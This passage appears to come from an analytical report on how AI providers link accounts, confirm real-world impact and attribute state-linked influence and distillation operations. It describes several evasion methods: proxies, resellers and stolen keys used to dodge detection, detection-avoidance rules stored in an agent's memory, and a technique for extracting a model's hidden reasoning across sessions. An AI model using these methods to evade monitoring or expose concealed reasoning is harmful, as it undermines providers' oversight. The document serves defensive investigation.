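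Anthropic was more willing to treat separate groups as one cluster in the case of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding payment. It describes several groups of hackers as suspected affiliates with their own tools and workflows, but says their approaches and objectives showed that they belonged to one overall operation. This is fairly weak evidence, since many extortionists steal passwords, copy customer data and threaten to publish it. Anthropic may have had better evidence that it chose not to publish.

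### Shared instruction files: the MEK/NCRI case

Anthropic linked a set of Claude users to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group, and its political front, the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI). The users showed no visible signs of coordination and shared no account infrastructure, so a search for common payment cards or internet addresses would presumably not have connected them.

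The accounts were also used for very different tasks. In one, Claude impersonated a real activist on Telegram, reading about 8,400 of his posts and then holding live conversations with his contacts. Others included profiling people inside Iran, running groups of Instagram accounts and creating artificial spokespeople. A system that sorted activity by type of misuse might have sent these tasks to separate investigators.

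A shared AI agent platform called "Viktor" connected the users. Each workspace on the platform had its own long-term memory files, in which users stored lists of banned words, approved sources, rules for managing accounts and ways to avoid detection. Anthropic found the same playbook in every workspace. The memory files let the agent keep producing material without a person directing every session. One user loaded the MEK's founding doctrine into memory as "strategic base data" for the others.

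Finding the same long instruction file in two accounts can be very strong evidence that they are linked, because two people are unlikely to write the same one independently. Shared files also explain how members of a group can act consistently with little contact. Anthropic says that with central set-ups of this kind, the people producing content never had to coordinate with or even know one another.

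But files are easy to copy. Anthropic mentions an influence operator who was building a course to teach others a workflow, and its students could end up with nearly identical instructions while working for different clients. Sincere supporters of a political movement also share slogans and sources. Most of the output in this case replaced the 2022 protest slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom" with the MEK's version, "Woman, Resistance, Freedom". That suggests sympathy with the MEK, but many people outside the operation share that sympathy. The private rules for avoiding detection are better evidence of membership, since an ordinary supporter would have no obvious way to get them.

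Anthropic also found that at least four of the people worked for official NCRI media outlets, and that their messages mentioned a committee that approved material and a review process that ran from correctors to managers. The messages also used the phrase "per our contract". Anthropic concluded that central direction was likely but couldn't verify how much control there was. There is good evidence that these people used a common system, but weaker evidence that one office gave all the orders.

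Two Iranian surveillance units together ran 16 Claude accounts. They used different methods and shared no code or personnel, but both built tools for the same government case-management system, "Arman". Anthropic called them two linked units, which sensibly records the connection without claiming that everyone belonged to one team. A dataset with only one column for cluster membership would lose that distinction.

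### Registration, payment and network details: illicit distillation

The largest groups of accounts come from companies that copy a competitor's model through distillation, which means training one AI model on the output of another. Developers also do this legitimately with their own models. Anthropic gave these figures for 2026:

| Lab | Accounts | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 3,500 at the daily peak; nearly 5,000 in one pool | Over 151 million, May to July |
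| Moonshot | 5,380 in one proxy network | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Not given | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu | 273 in a ten-day campaign | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 in 20 days |

A large cluster can be made up of accounts that each send few requests. Alibaba sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day at its peak, or roughly 850 per account, while Xiaomi averaged about 13 per account. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude. If it used all 5,380 of its accounts, each sent fewer than six requests a day, which is less than many office workers send. A limit on individual accounts might stop Alibaba, but a provider has to add up the traffic across accounts to notice Moonshot.

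Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the clearest description of how to link accounts. It covers earlier campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic compared internet addresses, examined the technical data attached to requests, looked for common infrastructure and in some cases checked its findings with other companies. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, had identical traffic patterns and synchronised their activity. Anthropic interpreted this as load balancing, which means spreading work over many accounts to increase capacity and avoid detection.

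The prompts added to the evidence. A request for careful data analysis looks normal from one customer, but when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times, they appear to be collecting training data.

Labs and their suppliers try to remove these links. One of Alibaba's pools relied on disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which send traffic through ordinary household connections. Moonshot's earlier campaign mixed several types of account and several ways of reaching Claude, and Anthropic says this variety made the coordination harder to detect. Both methods make a provider more likely to split one network into several clusters, because a search for one shared trait will find only part of the network.

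Resellers cause the opposite problem, making several actors look like one. Labs often reach Claude through proxy services that control thousands of accounts and sell access to many customers. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated requests. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Shared registration details identify the reseller rather than its customers, and attributing every account to Alibaba would combine the activity of three competing companies. The account totals in the table shouldn't be added together, because one account may have served several labs.

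A single account can contain several actors. Anthropic investigated one that was created with a random email address and used the same proxies as a banned account farm. It turned out to be a relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom used it to draft a grant application about poxviruses. Stolen API keys, the codes that software uses to connect to a provider, create a similar problem. A French-speaking hacktivist rotated among stolen keys so that the attacks blended in with the owners' normal traffic. Linking whole accounts would have put the keys' owners in the attacker's cluster.

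Several matches may also be weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose that one unrelated account in 1,000 uses the same range of internet addresses as a suspect, and one in 1,000 has the same pattern of email address. If the two traits are independent, only one unrelated account in a million will share both. But if a reseller supplies both the internet address and the email account, all of its customers will share both traits, and the second match adds almost no evidence.

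Links based on commercial VPNs, which hide a user's location, need the same caution because many subscribers can use the same exit node, the server from which a VPN's traffic enters the open internet. In the Chinese case that included the security bureau, Anthropic found a shared VPN exit node in two of three related operations. It names no other technical link for that case, and this one doesn't cover the third operation. In the contractor's case, Anthropic had high confidence that two clusters belonged to one actor and cited "shared infrastructure", but didn't specify what they shared. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the link was as weak as a VPN node or as strong as a private server.

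Behaviour after a ban is harder to disguise. When Anthropic closed Alibaba's pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. If the same work soon resumes elsewhere, both pools probably served the same user, whatever names are on the accounts. Traffic can also shift when a new model is released, as when MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours. Honest customers try new models on release day too, so such a shift helps link accounts only alongside other evidence.

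Shared techniques are a less reliable basis for linking accounts. Moonshot and DeepSeek both found a way to recover reasoning that Claude was meant to keep hidden. They saved a coded reference to it, opened a new session and got Claude to turn the reference back into text. Anthropic nevertheless treated the labs as separate actors, since competitors can discover or copy the same technique.

Even correct links can mislead readers about what each account did. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a group of Russian freelancers building software for a swarm of armed drones. Eight of the accounts contained only ordinary freelance work. Grouping all nine makes sense if the aim is to stop the people involved, but it would be a mistake to use those eight as examples of weapons-related prompts when training or testing a detector.

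Other providers publish less detail to compare. Google Threat Intelligence Group described an attempt to copy Gemini's reasoning that involved more than 100,000 prompts, but did not say how many accounts sent them or, if there was more than one, how it connected them. The attempt involved far fewer exchanges than Alibaba's.

### Interactions between social media accounts: "Tech and Tariffs"

Investigators can also link accounts by how they interact with each other on social media. Operators need some of these interactions to make their posts look popular, but the interactions leave a public record. According to OpenAI, a work report by the people behind "Data Center Bandwagon" recommended having accounts interact to amplify messages, but also keeping their activity separate so that Facebook wouldn't detect the coordination.

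The most detailed example is in OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026). OpenAI started with the ChatGPT accounts and the X accounts that posted their material. It had also found a second set of X accounts, whose posts falsely claimed that ChatGPT had exposed their data. None of those posts appeared to contain text from OpenAI's models, so nothing in ChatGPT's logs connected the two sets.

Two kinds of interaction on X linked the two sets of accounts. A ChatGPT account in "Tech and Tariffs" wrote a post about American intelligence agencies hacking mobile networks, and accounts from the second set reposted it. Later, accounts from both sets quoted the same post by an unrelated, verified user within a few hours of each other.

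Quoting the same post is weak evidence that accounts are linked if the post is popular, because thousands of strangers may quote it on the same day. So OpenAI checked the other accounts that had quoted the post and judged that they all appeared to be fake. The accounts were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers, and X seems to have suspended them all on its own initiative. Ordinary public interest is therefore an unlikely explanation for the quotes.

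It's still possible that a commercial seller of fake engagement used the same accounts for two clients. Accounts from the same seller's stock would have similar ages and follower counts. X's suspensions support the view that the accounts were fake, but they don't show who controlled them. OpenAI said only that the two sets were "likely" part of one network, which fits the evidence. OpenAI was also the target of the false claims, which gives readers another reason to examine its evidence and not just its conclusion.

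OpenAI then found a possible link to an older campaign, described in its *Operation “Nine–emdash Line”* (2025). That campaign, also from China, had criticised Vietnam, Hong Kong activists and the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos. The X account that posted a "Tech and Tariffs" cartoon of Donald Trump had also posted images of Marcos that "Nine-emdash Line" accounts had shared earlier. OpenAI judged that this overlap was not enough to establish a connection, but thought it strengthened the impression of related Chinese activity on X.

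The difference between the two decisions is reasonable. Anyone who sees an image can save it and post it months later, so reuse requires no contact between the accounts. Without contact, it is harder to explain why obscure fake accounts would repost each other's material and converge on the same stranger's post within hours. The first link was also based on two separate interactions, while the second was based on one account and a set of images already in circulation.

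The social media accounts of "Nine-emdash Line" resembled Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese influence operation. Some of its videos had also appeared in another campaign, identified by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, that resembled Spamouflage too. OpenAI found no technical links to Spamouflage and treated the operations as separate. If it had accepted every resemblance as a link, it would have combined the cartoons about tariffs, "Nine-emdash Line" and Spamouflage into a single operation covering several years of Chinese activity.

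## Confirming what happened outside the model

A correctly linked cluster may still belong to people who drafted propaganda but never posted it. The provider's logs contain only requests and drafts. To learn whether anyone carried out the operation, investigators have to search for the text on other sites, compare the operators' paperwork with real events, or find someone else who saw the results.

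### Ranking the evidence

Five kinds of evidence recur in the published cases. The table ranks them from strongest to weakest by how hard each would be to explain if the operation had never happened.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match between model output and a published post | The text left the model and reached the public | Covers only the posts that investigators found |
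| Takedown by a separate platform | A second company judged the accounts abusive from its own data | The platform may have acted on the provider's tip |
| Independent reporting | An event or publication was real | Reporters often can't tell who was behind it |
| Near match | A post probably came from the operation | News copy and common phrases also look alike |
| Operators' own paperwork | Staff wrote down a plan or a claim | Staff exaggerate and take credit for other people's work |

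The order applies to each kind of evidence on its own, but combinations can be much stronger. An internal report is weak evidence that its author sent a fake email to a school. If the report quotes the email and a newspaper prints the same text a month later, the claim becomes very hard to dismiss.

Strong evidence for one claim can also leave another unproven. An exact match between a model's output and an online post is excellent evidence that someone published the text, but it doesn't show that anyone read it. A newspaper article may prove that a hoax fooled people without showing who planned it.

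### Exact and near matches

To find an exact match, an investigator searches social media for a sentence from the model's output and checks whether the post came before or after the conversation. The order matters because people also paste existing text into a chatbot to translate or shorten it. If the post is older than the conversation, the model didn't write it.

Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) includes a good example from OpenAI's February 2026 report. Six X accounts posted comments that match a single batch of text from one ChatGPT account. One short comment could match by chance, but six from the same batch almost certainly couldn't. The match also shows that the comments of six supposedly separate people came from one source.

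Outsiders can't repeat this check without the logs, and software that tries to recognise AI-written text is a poor substitute. In Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*, Naushad UzZaman of the technology company Blackbird.AI said that reliable detectors didn't exist and that many of the results schools had used to punish students were false. Even a perfect detector would show only that a machine wrote a post, and many machine-written posts are harmless.

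Operators often edit a draft before they post it, which leaves a near match. One common way to measure the similarity is to list every run of three consecutive words in each text and calculate

similarity = shared runs / all distinct runs

If each text has 40 runs and they share 25, the similarity is 25 / (40 + 40 − 25), or about 45%. That would be striking for two personal comments but not for two news stories about the same speech, which will contain the same quotations. A strange mistake in both texts can be better evidence than a high score.

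In its case on Russian state media, Anthropic found some of Claude's text published word for word, including one Telegram post with about 2,000 views. These matches show that the four users were not only experimenting, but the share of their output that reached the public is unknown.

A random sample would give a rough estimate of the share of outputs that were published. Suppose Anthropic drew 200 outputs at random, searched for each one, and found 30. At least 15% of the sample would have been published, and the true share could be much higher, because searches miss edited text, deleted posts and private channels. Searching only for the most distinctive passages finds matches faster but can't be used to estimate the share.

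The view count can't be used to estimate views of the other posts either. Multiplying 2,000 by the number of drafts would assume that every draft was posted and that this post was typical, but widely shared posts are probably easier to find.

### Paperwork that matched behaviour: "Sneer Review"

The performance review from the Chinese operation that OpenAI named "Sneer Review" closely matched the network's behaviour. The review is unusually good documentary evidence because it described the staff's procedures.

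Staff have less reason to lie about procedures than about results. An employee who writes "we persuaded thousands of readers" is asking for praise, and the claim is hard to check. An investigator can check descriptions of how the team creates and uses accounts by looking for that activity on the platform, where OpenAI found it.

The match is still weaker evidence than a published post that repeats the model's exact words. If several teams worked from the same manual, one team's review could describe another team's network just as well. It would also help to know how specific the matching steps were, because many operations create fake accounts and have them reply to one another, and a match on those two steps alone would be weak evidence.

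The figures are the least trustworthy part of this kind of paperwork. CNA reported that the Iranian operators OpenAI described in October 2026 measured their social media impact with what OpenAI called a deceptive calculation.

### A second company's takedown: Stoic

In May 2024, OpenAI and Meta separately named an Israeli firm, Stoic, as the source of a covert campaign. OpenAI had found people using its models to write articles and comments for Instagram, Facebook and X, and to invent names and biographies for fake accounts. Some of the activity targeted elections in India. Meta removed 510 Facebook accounts. It also banned the firm and sent it a cease-and-desist letter, as KQED reported.

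OpenAI had the drafts, while Meta could examine the accounts that posted on its own sites, so if OpenAI had misread its logs, Meta would have been unlikely to make the same mistake. The confirmation would be weaker if one company had started from the other's tip, but Meta would still have had to find the accounts before removing them.

Meta's total describes the operation's presence on Facebook, not the number of people at Stoic, the number of ChatGPT accounts they used, or the operation's influence. OpenAI said in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) that its services had not significantly increased the audiences of the operations of that period. Nimmo explained at the time that AI could help produce and translate content but didn't solve the problem of reaching people credibly.

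A takedown is most useful when the platform explains it, as Meta did when it named a company. An unexplained suspension is weaker confirmation because platforms also suspend accounts for ordinary spam. The suspensions on X in "Tech and Tariffs" appear to have been unexplained.

### Checking a website by sample: the Burke Institute

The Russian think tank case of August 2026 began with AI-generated posts that OpenAI found on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. Some came from accounts with the name and logo of the International Burke Institute, and others from apparently ordinary users who posted little except the institute's articles. The institute called itself an expert community, gave an address in Israel, and published a "sovereignty index" favorable to Russia.

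OpenAI could match the posts to its logs but not the articles on the institute's website, so it checked a sample of 36 articles that appeared under experts' names from September 2025 to May 2026. Of these, 34 were copies. One was a Cambridge University Press article on the China–Pakistan Economic Corridor, credited to the wrong professor. Another came from the Migration Policy Institute and appeared under the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry.

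If the 36 articles were a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share of copies among all such articles would run from about 81% to 99%. OpenAI didn't explain how it chose the articles, so the interval is only a guide. The interval also doesn't apply to the institute's reports on individual countries, which weren't in the sample.

Outsiders could check much of this without access to ChatGPT. Brandt, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, wrote that the institute listed at least three of the council's current and former experts and that none of them had heard of it. UNICEF denied having a partnership with the institute. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), a reporter at Fortune, found nothing published before October 2025 in archived copies of the site, although someone had registered the domain in February. The institute rejected OpenAI's claims.

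The copied articles are strong evidence that the site deceived its readers, but they don't prove that Russians ran it. OpenAI found traces of a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions. It couldn't determine how they were connected to the institute or to the ChatGPT users in Russia. A dishonest institute could have hired Russian marketers who had no control over it, so the evidence that people in Russia promoted the institute is stronger than the evidence that they created it.

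Independent researchers sometimes add facts that the provider didn't have. Vanguard, a Nigerian newspaper, described how the African organisation Code for Africa followed up a brief OpenAI case study about a commentator called "Dr Manuel Godsin". Code for Africa confirmed that Godsin didn't exist. Reverse-image searches linked his photographs to an apparently real man in St Petersburg whose known qualifications didn't match those in Godsin's bylines. Code for Africa was independently checking a case that OpenAI had already found.

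### How the Breakout Scale works

Once investigators have confirmed that material reached the public, they can use the Breakout Scale to describe how far it spread. Nimmo proposed the scale in a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution, before he joined OpenAI.

| Category | How far the operation spread | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, with no breakout | Little engagement there and no copies found elsewhere | "Tech and Tariffs" |
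| Two | Several platforms with no breakout, or one platform with breakout | Copies on several platforms, or shares by real users on one | "Nine–emdash Line", LKM |
| Three | Several platforms, with breakout to real users | Engagement from people outside the operation | Burke Institute |
| Four | Beyond social media into established media | An outlet that publishes the material uncritically | The Iranian article campaign of October 2026 |
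| Five | Amplification by a politician, celebrity or other prominent person | A public statement that can be traced to the operation | "Dark Clark" |
| Six | A policy response, other concrete action or a call for violence | An official decision or real-world act, and a link to the operation, or the call itself | None of OpenAI's cases by October 2026 |

"Breakout" means that a message leaves the community where the operators planted it. The evidence for Categories One and Two is therefore mostly that investigators found no wider spread. In the "Nine–emdash Line" case, OpenAI found that the only replies and reposts often came from the operation's other accounts. Similarly, *AI scaling fake newsrooms, surveillance, and online dating scams* (Shivam, 2026) attributes Anthropic's Category Two rating of LKM to the articles circulating among the network's own websites and matching accounts, with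 no sign of significant breakout.

Higher ratings need positive evidence, but a single example can be enough. One newspaper article can move an operation to Category Four even if nobody read its other thousand posts. The rating describes the farthest point the operation reached, so it can rise just because investigators searched longer. Averaging ratings across cases isn't meaningful, because the scale doesn't define Category Four as twice as serious as Category Two.

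A high view count doesn't necessarily amount to breakout. In October 2024, OpenAI placed "Stop News" in Category Three, largely because of apparent "information partnerships". When OpenAI looked at the operation again in 2025, the operation's main X account had 172 followers. Its YouTube channel listed about 255,000 views across 50 videos, or about 5,100 per video, but OpenAI saw no evidence that anyone had reshared the videos or any media had cited them.

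OpenAI's rating of the Burke Institute is also debatable. OpenAI put it at the lower end of Category Three because the institute had used several platforms and some material seemed to have reached authentic audiences. Most posts had few views, but the associated Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. People can buy followers, so these counts are weaker evidence of breakout than reposts by users with an established history.

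According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI concluded from the 30 influence operations it had exposed that operations tend to reach further when they place content in real media outlets than when they rely on fake social media accounts. This is very plausible, but if reach is measured on the Breakout Scale, it is partly true by definition, because publication in an established outlet earns an operation a Category Four rating.

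### "Dark Clark": a campaign known mainly from its own reports

"Dark Clark", which OpenAI disclosed on 8 October 2026, is the highest-rated operation the company has disrupted. Most of the evidence came from the operators' own documents. The users wrote mainly in Russian, connected through VPNs and appeared to be in Russia, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. They mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, but they also tried to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia.

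The operators used ChatGPT mostly for internal reporting, so OpenAI had relatively little text to match with published posts. It had to treat many of those reports as lists of claims to check.

#### A front organisation with real employees

The name comes from "Mia Clark", a fake persona the operators appear to have used to manage an organisation called the Social Research Center. The centre presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. It hired local people to interview experts and write reports. OpenAI found no sign that these employees knew they were working for Russians.

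In *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network*, Lautman puts the centre's output at more than 60 articles, many of them original research, whereas the Burke Institute mostly copied other people's work. OpenAI called the centre the most complex attempt to run a front identity that it had disrupted.

The evidence of Russian control comes from internal reports about salaries, hiring and dismissals. According to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI*, a Bulgarian summary of NBC News' coverage, OpenAI concluded from these reports that the operators probably controlled the centre, rather than merely working for it or monitoring it. Routine personnel records are more convincing than boasts about political success. Someone could invent employees to steal their wages, but the centre's published research makes that unlikely.

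#### Which claims had outside support

The operators also described hoaxes in several countries. OpenAI could match some of them to news coverage, fact-checks or official denials, but not all.

| Claim in the operators' reports | Outside evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| They tricked schools in Peru into holding events about Ukraine | The Peruvian outlet Extra reported one event; Polish media covered the story | Who sent the emails, and how many schools took part |
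| They tricked schools in Ecuador into holding a loyalty oath | A viral video, press coverage and a ministerial denial | Who sent the emails |
| They spread a fake recording of Ukraine's consul in Ecuador and a video about recruitment for the war | The video became popular on TikTok; fact-checks and denials followed some of the operation's claims | Whether they made the video or only spread it |
| They spread a fake recording about water cuts in Bolivia | An official denial | Whether the recording was new |
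| They were behind a false story about Argentina's president and graffiti against him | Earlier links to another Russian network | Whether they took part or borrowed the credit |

In the Peruvian hoax of May 2026, the operators said they had created an email address that appeared to belong to Lima's regional education authority and told schools to hold events about Ukraine. The instructions mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader of the Second World War era. Some Ukrainians admire him, but many Poles revile him because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. According to Lautman's account of the reports, some schools sent back photographs.

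KJZZ reported that Extra had covered one such event at a Peruvian school. After the story reached the Polish press, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament proposed an entry ban for Bandera's professed supporters. The event, the coverage and the politician's reaction are all public, but the claim that Russians sent the emails comes from their own reports.

There is better outside evidence for the Ecuadorian hoax. The operators said they had used a fake email address to persuade schools to hold a ceremony of loyalty to President Daniel Noboa and Erik Prince, the founder of the private military company Blackwater. Glavcom's *Від фальшивих листів до аудіофейків*, a Ukrainian summary of OpenAI's findings, describes how OpenAI matched this claim to reports in the Ecuadorian press and a denial from the education ministry.

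The ministry had issued that denial almost four months before OpenAI published the case. In Swissinfo's *Ecuador niega haber ordenado juramentos en escuelas en apoyo a Noboa*, from 16 June, Education Minister Gilda Alcívar said that someone had cloned a ministry address and emailed schools in Quito and Guayaquil. Children at one school had taken the oath, and a video of it had gone viral. Teleamazonas' *Ministra presenta denuncia por 'manipulación política' de niños en aulas de Ecuador* (2026) adds that the emails dated from mid-April, described the programme as compulsory and told schools to send photographs to the same address. Alcívar filed a criminal complaint.

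She confirmed the fake address and the deception, but she blamed open opponents of the government. Her statement is strong evidence that the hoax happened, but taken alone, it suggests that Russia was not responsible. She may have guessed wrong, since she spoke long before OpenAI disclosed what the operators had written.

The similarity between the two school hoaxes helps the case against the operators. In both countries, someone impersonated an education authority and ordered schools to hold a politically embarrassing event. Schools in one country were required to send photographs, and schools in the other sent them, according to the operators. The resemblance is less persuasive if the operators first described the Peruvian emails after 16 June, when Alcívar made the method public, because they could have borrowed the details from her. OpenAI's logs should contain the dates of those descriptions,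 which would be more useful here than another newspaper article about the event.

#### A possible near match in Bolivia

The Bolivian case shows the risk of treating similar material as identical. According to 24 Chasa, the operation spread a fake recording of a state water company employee during anti-government protests in May. In the recording, the speaker claimed that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied this.

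A local article about a recording on water cuts, from the same month and city, does not confirm this. In Red Uno's *EPSAS desmiente corte de agua por bloqueos y denuncia difusión de audios* (2026), published on 13 May, the public water company that serves La Paz denies a viral recording that claimed protesters would close valves at the reservoirs. The recording in OpenAI's case blamed the government.

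The company also said that its recording had circulated before, so the two may be different hoaxes. If they are the same, the operators may have revived an old recording and reported it as new work. A researcher who added the Red Uno article to a database as confirmation of "Dark Clark" would be claiming more than the article supports.

#### Events the operators wanted to claim

The operators asked for incidents they could take credit for, which makes all their claims less trustworthy but also helps investigators judge which ones are credible. If an operator asks for a list of recent incidents and then reports one of them as a success, OpenAI can discount that claim. A claim is much more credible if the operator writes a script and a matching recording appears later.

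Some of the material at least partly passes that second test. Antoniuk reports that the operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and that some of these circulated online. This is better evidence than a report written after the event.

The Argentine claims are harder to judge. The operators took credit for a false story that President Javier Milei had bought expensive Cartier collars for his dogs, and for anti-Milei graffiti in Buenos Aires. Lautman notes that others had already linked both to Politology, a Russian influence network. OpenAI couldn't tell whether the operators were connected to that network or were claiming its work as their own, so the two incidents are poor evidence of what "Dark Clark" did.

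### Does the evidence support Category Five?

OpenAI rated the operation Category Five because it appeared to have prompted politicians to comment publicly. The rating depends on two claims, that the operators started the story and that prominent people spread it. The evidence for the second claim is much better than the evidence for the first.

The Polish politician's reaction is the clearest example. It followed a news report about a real school event and carried the story to a new political audience. The reaction counts even though the event was real, because the deception concerned who had asked the school to hold it. But the politician only suggested banning people from entering, which doesn't by itself justify Category Six.

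Ecuador may offer another example. Alcívar's video showed a publication by Rafael Correa, the country's former president, who had repeated the claim about an order to schools. A former president repeating a hoax to his followers fits the original definition of Category Five very closely. Alcívar's denial fits less well, because officials often comment on a rumour to stop it. Counting every denial as amplification would give a quickly debunked hoax the same rating as one that a politician had endorsed.

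The schools' concrete action and the criminal complaint filed by Ecuador's education minister could also support Category Six, but neither is much like a government changing its policy because it believed the operation. The ceremonies were part of how the operators staged the hoax, not a response to propaganda that had already spread. The minister filed the complaint to find those responsible.

The weaker claim is that the operators sent the emails. It comes from reports by people known to have taken credit for other events, and neither the Peruvian coverage nor Alcívar's statement identifies them. Still, Category Five is reasonable if the operators were behind even one of the two school hoaxes. The hoaxes used similar methods, and the operators produced other fake documents that did circulate. Category Five is therefore probably right, but it deserves less confidence than a rating based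 on exact matches.

If the operators invented their role in both school hoaxes, the rating would depend on the recordings and video, which the available accounts link to fact-checks and official denials. The accounts don't identify a politician who repeated any of that material as true. Category Five would then be hard to defend, but Category Three or Four might still fit, depending on whether real users or news outlets spread the material uncritically.

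The rating applies to the whole operation, including the emails, the front organisation and the local employees, so it does not measure what AI alone achieved. The operators used ChatGPT mainly for help writing to their superiors. OpenAI said the operation closely resembled complex campaigns from before the AI age, with AI making some of the work easier.

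## Deciding who was behind an operation

Investigators may know that an operation took place without knowing who ordered it. Attribution combines four judgements: which country the operation came from, who the operators were, who employed them, and who commissioned or paid for the work (the sponsor). Each needs its own evidence. For example, prompts in Russian suggest where a user comes from, but not who employs them. A payslip identifies the employer, but that employer may be a contractor working for somebody else.

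Providers often stop partway. This table gives the furthest point that Anthropic or OpenAI reached on each question in seven cases.

| Case | Country | Operators | Employer | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Iranian institutions | Iran | People whose roles public sources confirm | Probably the institutions themselves | Three named state-aligned institutions |
| Central African Republic | Russia, operating from Bangui | People whose identities an outside group confirmed | Politology | Russian state |
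| UAE | Not stated | One unnamed person | Not stated | UAE government officials (high confidence) |
| Malaysia | Turkey | Not named | BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri | Unknown |
| "Data Center Bandwagon" | Likely China | Likely a social media team | Likely a private technology company, unnamed | Provincial-level government clients, unnamed |
| Uyghur recruitment | China | Not named | A contractor (low confidence) | Chinese state security |
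| "Tech and Tariffs" | Likely China | Users familiar with police terms | Not established | Not established |

The steps don't always come in order. Anthropic named a sponsor in the UAE case without naming the operator's employer, and it named a company in the Malaysian case without finding the client.

### Users who named their employers: Iran

Anthropic's best-documented attribution covers three Iranian operations. The users reached Claude through VPNs and foreign phone numbers, because Anthropic blocks access from Iran. But they repeatedly told Claude their locations, institutions and jobs. Their documents had official branding in the footers, and public sources confirmed the roles of people involved.

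One operation belonged to the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization (ICCO), which is part of Iran's culture ministry and works through cultural attachés abroad. Another ran a "cognitive warfare" command room from a seminary in Mashhad for a provincial propaganda office. The third belonged to the Bina Cultural Observatory, part of the Islamic Propaganda Organization.

None of this evidence would be enough on its own. A user can lie about their job, and anyone can copy a logo. A public staff list may prove that a person holds a post, but not that they used a particular Claude account. Anthropic addressed this problem in the Bina case by linking the activity to a director-level official through both public sources and account telemetry, the technical data an account generates. Anthropic mentions no telemetry match for the individuals in the other two operations.

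The branding needs particular care because these users were practised at speaking in other people's names. One wrote messages in the voice of a spokesperson for the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and the network attributed false claims to the American think tanks CSIS, Brookings and RAND. They could also have put a ministry's logo on a plan of their own. But the ICCO documents included a nine-part portfolio of foreign influence projects and detailed plans for the Supreme Leader's funeral, which an outsider would have little reason to produce in private.

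Anthropic says that each user worked "within or on behalf of" the institution. This leaves some doubt about whether the institution employed all of them, but very little doubt that they were working for it.

### Confirmation from outside: the Central African Republic

The attribution of the Central African Republic operation to Russia rests on three steps. All Eyes on Wagner confirmed the identities of the people involved. Anthropic then connected its user to Politology, the influence branch of the Wagner Group and its successor, Africa Corps, and judged that the user was Politology's local media coordinator. Anthropic also wrote that Politology was "assessed" to have come under the control of Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, in late 2023.

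All Eyes on Wagner had also supplied the original tip, so if the group had started with the wrong person, its confirmation could have repeated the mistake. Claude's logs make this unlikely. The user had Claude write employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". The user also drafted statements for spokespeople at the Russian House, a cultural centre in Bangui, and coordinated with the Russian state outlets RT, Sputnik Afrique and TASS.

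These records are strong evidence that the user worked for Russian interests. They don't include an order from the SVR, so the connection to the SVR depends on the assessment of Politology, and Anthropic doesn't say who made that assessment. It is therefore safer to say that a Politology coordinator ran the operation than that Russian intelligence did, although Anthropic does call it state-directed.

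### Recipients and sponsors: the UAE

In the UAE case, one person used a Claude persona called "Deadshot" to run a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement. The work included about 300 fake influencer accounts, profiles of 18 members of the European Parliament and prominent journalists, and testimony for two speakers at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic had high confidence that the operation was linked to UAE government officials.

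The most specific evidence Anthropic published is a "doctrine file", a set of standing instructions that the user applied across hundreds of sessions. The file named senior UAE officials as the intended recipients of the work, and the user prepared several documents for direct delivery to them. Anthropic also found that the user had funded the social media network. An internal report described the network's "independence" as its "greatest strategic asset".

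Addressing reports to senior officials doesn't prove that those officials sponsored the work, since a consultant hoping to win a contract would address sample reports to them too. Anthropic doesn't say where the user's money came from, so the funding doesn't settle the question. An official's comments on a draft, or an invoice that somebody in the government had paid, would be much better evidence that the government directed the work.

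Still, a speculative pitch probably wouldn't involve hundreds of sessions and a paid network of 300 accounts. Government direction is more plausible, and Anthropic may have evidence it chose not to release. *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Abu Dhabi, the UAE's capital emirate, owns part of Anthropic, so the company also had little to gain from a careless accusation. But the published evidence alone doesn't justify high confidence in that explanation.

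The UAE did not immediately respond to questions from the news agency AFP, according to AFP's story, which NDTV published as *Detected UAE-Linked Campaign To Influence Sudan Conflict Narratives*. The UAE has long denied supporting the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group fighting Sudan's army, but that denial doesn't address the Claude account.

### Contractors and their clients

Identifying the contractor that ran an operation often doesn't reveal who sponsored it. Contractors have several clients, do unpaid work to attract more, and sometimes pretend to have clients they don't.

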